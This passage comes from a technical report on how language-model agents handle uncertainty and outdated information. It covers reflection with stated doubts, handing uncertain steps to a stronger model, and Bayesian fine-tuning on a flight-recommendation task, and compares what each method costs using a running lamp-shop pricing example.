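Keeping doubts in the prompt mainly improved calibration, and reflection mainly raised success. Sampling several answers without using doubts produced more than half of the full method's gain in success, so the doubts account for only the remaining 5 or 6 percentage points. AUROC for the last step rose from 0.913 to 0.968 in ALFWorld and from 0.863 to 0.888 in WebShop.

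Reflection can also make an agent more confident in a bad plan. Confidence often rose more after reflection in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, which the researchers call "delusional confirmation". They report that the method corrected 14.3% of the plain agent's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. These figures match the overall gain of 10.7 points in ALFWorld only if both are percentages of all tasks.

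A threshold of 0.9 gave the best balance between effort and success. At 0.95, the agent put much more effort into checking trivial steps and gained little. In some runs, early reflection saved work by preventing a long, fruitless search. But frequent interruptions may not suit every task. In web research, Li and colleagues got better results by letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low.

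### Handing difficult steps to a stronger model

An agent in doubt can also pass the decision to a more capable model. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, tested this in April. A small, cheap model proposes each action, and the harness measures its uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of that action. One measure is perplexity:

exp(−(1/L) × Σ ln pᵢ),

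where L is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of each one. Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and 2 if it gave each token a 50% chance. When it passes a threshold, a large model reasons about the situation from scratch and chooses the action.

The researchers ran the small model on 100 practice tasks and chose the threshold that would have kept calls to the large model at a set average per task. The threshold therefore controls the expected number of large-model calls, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how many bad decisions get through.

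The signal is only moderately informative. GPT-5.2 labelled 2,411 steps from the practice tasks as correct or incorrect, and the measures based on action tokens separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. Measures based on the model's written reasoning did worse, at 0.60 to 0.68.

In ALFWorld, Qwen3-80B alone succeeded in 68.3% of tasks, and GPT-5.2 alone in 78.3%. When Qwen3-80B handed uncertain steps (about 15% of all decisions) to GPT-5.2, the pair succeeded in 80.8%. Handing over steps at random raised success to 77.0%, so most of the improvement came from having the stronger model make some of the decisions, regardless of which ones. Choosing them by uncertainty added 3.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

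In MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles, the same pair's score rose from 85.5% to 95.0%, compared with 93.0% for random handovers. The agents could see the whole grid in this test. Most of the models, including large ones, had performed poorly when they could see only part of it, so the result is weak evidence about performance under partial observability.

Reflection and handovers both depend on the agent being uncertain. After a silent change, such as the renamed calendar field in Xu and colleagues' tests, the agent may still be confident in an outdated method, and its confidence would then rarely fall below the threshold. Neither of these studies tested changes to the environment during a run.

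### Training models to update their beliefs

All the methods so far leave the model itself unchanged. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to learn from evidence. The task is to recommend one of three flights to a traveller in each of five rounds. The traveller has hidden preferences θ about departure time, duration, stops and price. After each round, the model sees which flight the traveller preferred. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to learn from these choices:

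P(θ | all choices so far) ∝ P(latest choice | θ) × P(θ | earlier choices).

One copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, learned from the traveller's true choices, and another learned from the recommendations of a program that follows Bayes' rule. The program is sometimes wrong, because a few choices do not fully reveal what a traveller wants. Even so, the copy trained on its recommendations made the ideal recommendation 84% of the time in new conversations, compared with 69% for the copy trained on true choices. The untrained model was close to the 33% expected by chance.

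A likely reason is that nothing in the first round reveals the traveller's taste. Training on the true choice in that round rewards a lucky guess, whereas the program's recommendation reflects only what the evidence supports. But the comparison partly favours the copy trained on the program, because "ideal" here is defined as agreement with that program.

The gains held when the researchers shuffled the evidence or made one of the traveller's choices random, but accuracy fell when three choices were random. All these tests used the flight task, so they don't show whether the skill would carry over to choosing suppliers.

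Writing beliefs down may help a trained model use them. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from a Bayesian agent. The paper reports that on tasks where the decision has to be computed from the belief, having the model write out that belief closed most of the gap. A 70-billion-parameter language model was a worse teacher than the Bayesian agent.

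The flight task is also a poor model of a changing world because the traveller's preferences never change. The ideal learner therefore gives old and new choices equal weight, whereas in the lamp shop, April's invoice should count for more than January's.

Suppose one invoice in ten is misleading, showing a high price when A's price is low, or the reverse. The agent begins with no idea which is true, receives three low invoices, and then starts to receive high ones. If it assumes that the price cannot change, each high invoice multiplies the odds of a high price by nine, and each low one divides them by nine. If it allows a 5% chance of a change each month, it first adjusts its belief p that the price is high to

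0.95p + 0.05(1 − p),

and then applies the same rule. The two assumptions lead to very different beliefs:

| High invoices in a row | Belief in a high price, assuming no change | Belief in a high price, allowing for change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1% | 35% |
| 2 | 10% | 84% |
| 3 | 50% | 97% |

The agent that rules out change needs four high invoices before it considers a high price more likely than not, while the agent that allows for change needs two. The second agent responds faster, but a single misleading invoice also causes it more doubt. Training only on fixed preferences does not teach a model to make this trade-off. The training by Singh and colleagues came closer to doing so because it included tasks with broken assumptions. It improved results on changed tasks, but these were computer tasks of the same general kind as the training tasks.

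### What the gains cost

The gains below come from different tasks and models, so their sizes do not rank the methods.

| Method | Measured gain | Extra cost | Did the facts change during the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily strategy review | 5 more days than daily reflection | A planning session every day | Demand varied, but there was no news or supplier change |
| Final check of the work | 3.3 points | 2 minutes per task | No |
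| Stated doubts and reflection | 10.7 to 13.6 points | At least three more answers at each doubtful step | No |
| Handover to a stronger model | 12.5 points in ALFWorld | The stronger model makes about 15% of decisions | No |
| Training on Bayesian recommendations | 15 points over training on true choices | Training, and a program that can compute the ideal answer | No |

Telling agents to check the stored result is a much simpler method, and it has stronger evidence under real change. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this instruction roughly doubled agents' success on services that had changed without notice, and it required only a few extra model calls per task.

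More computation does not always replace the need to check current conditions again. Averaging ten forecasts removes some of their random error, but if all ten rely on the same outdated price list, they share the errors it causes. Having a model reflect three times, or using a stronger model, has the same limitation if the model still receives the outdated list.

For the lamp shop, the best value is probably a harness that fetches A's current price before every order. This takes one extra tool call a month, can prevent a £500 loss, and works even when the model's output shows no uncertainty. The shop can then use reflection and the more expensive model only for questions that can't be answered from a price list, such as whether A's price rise will last.
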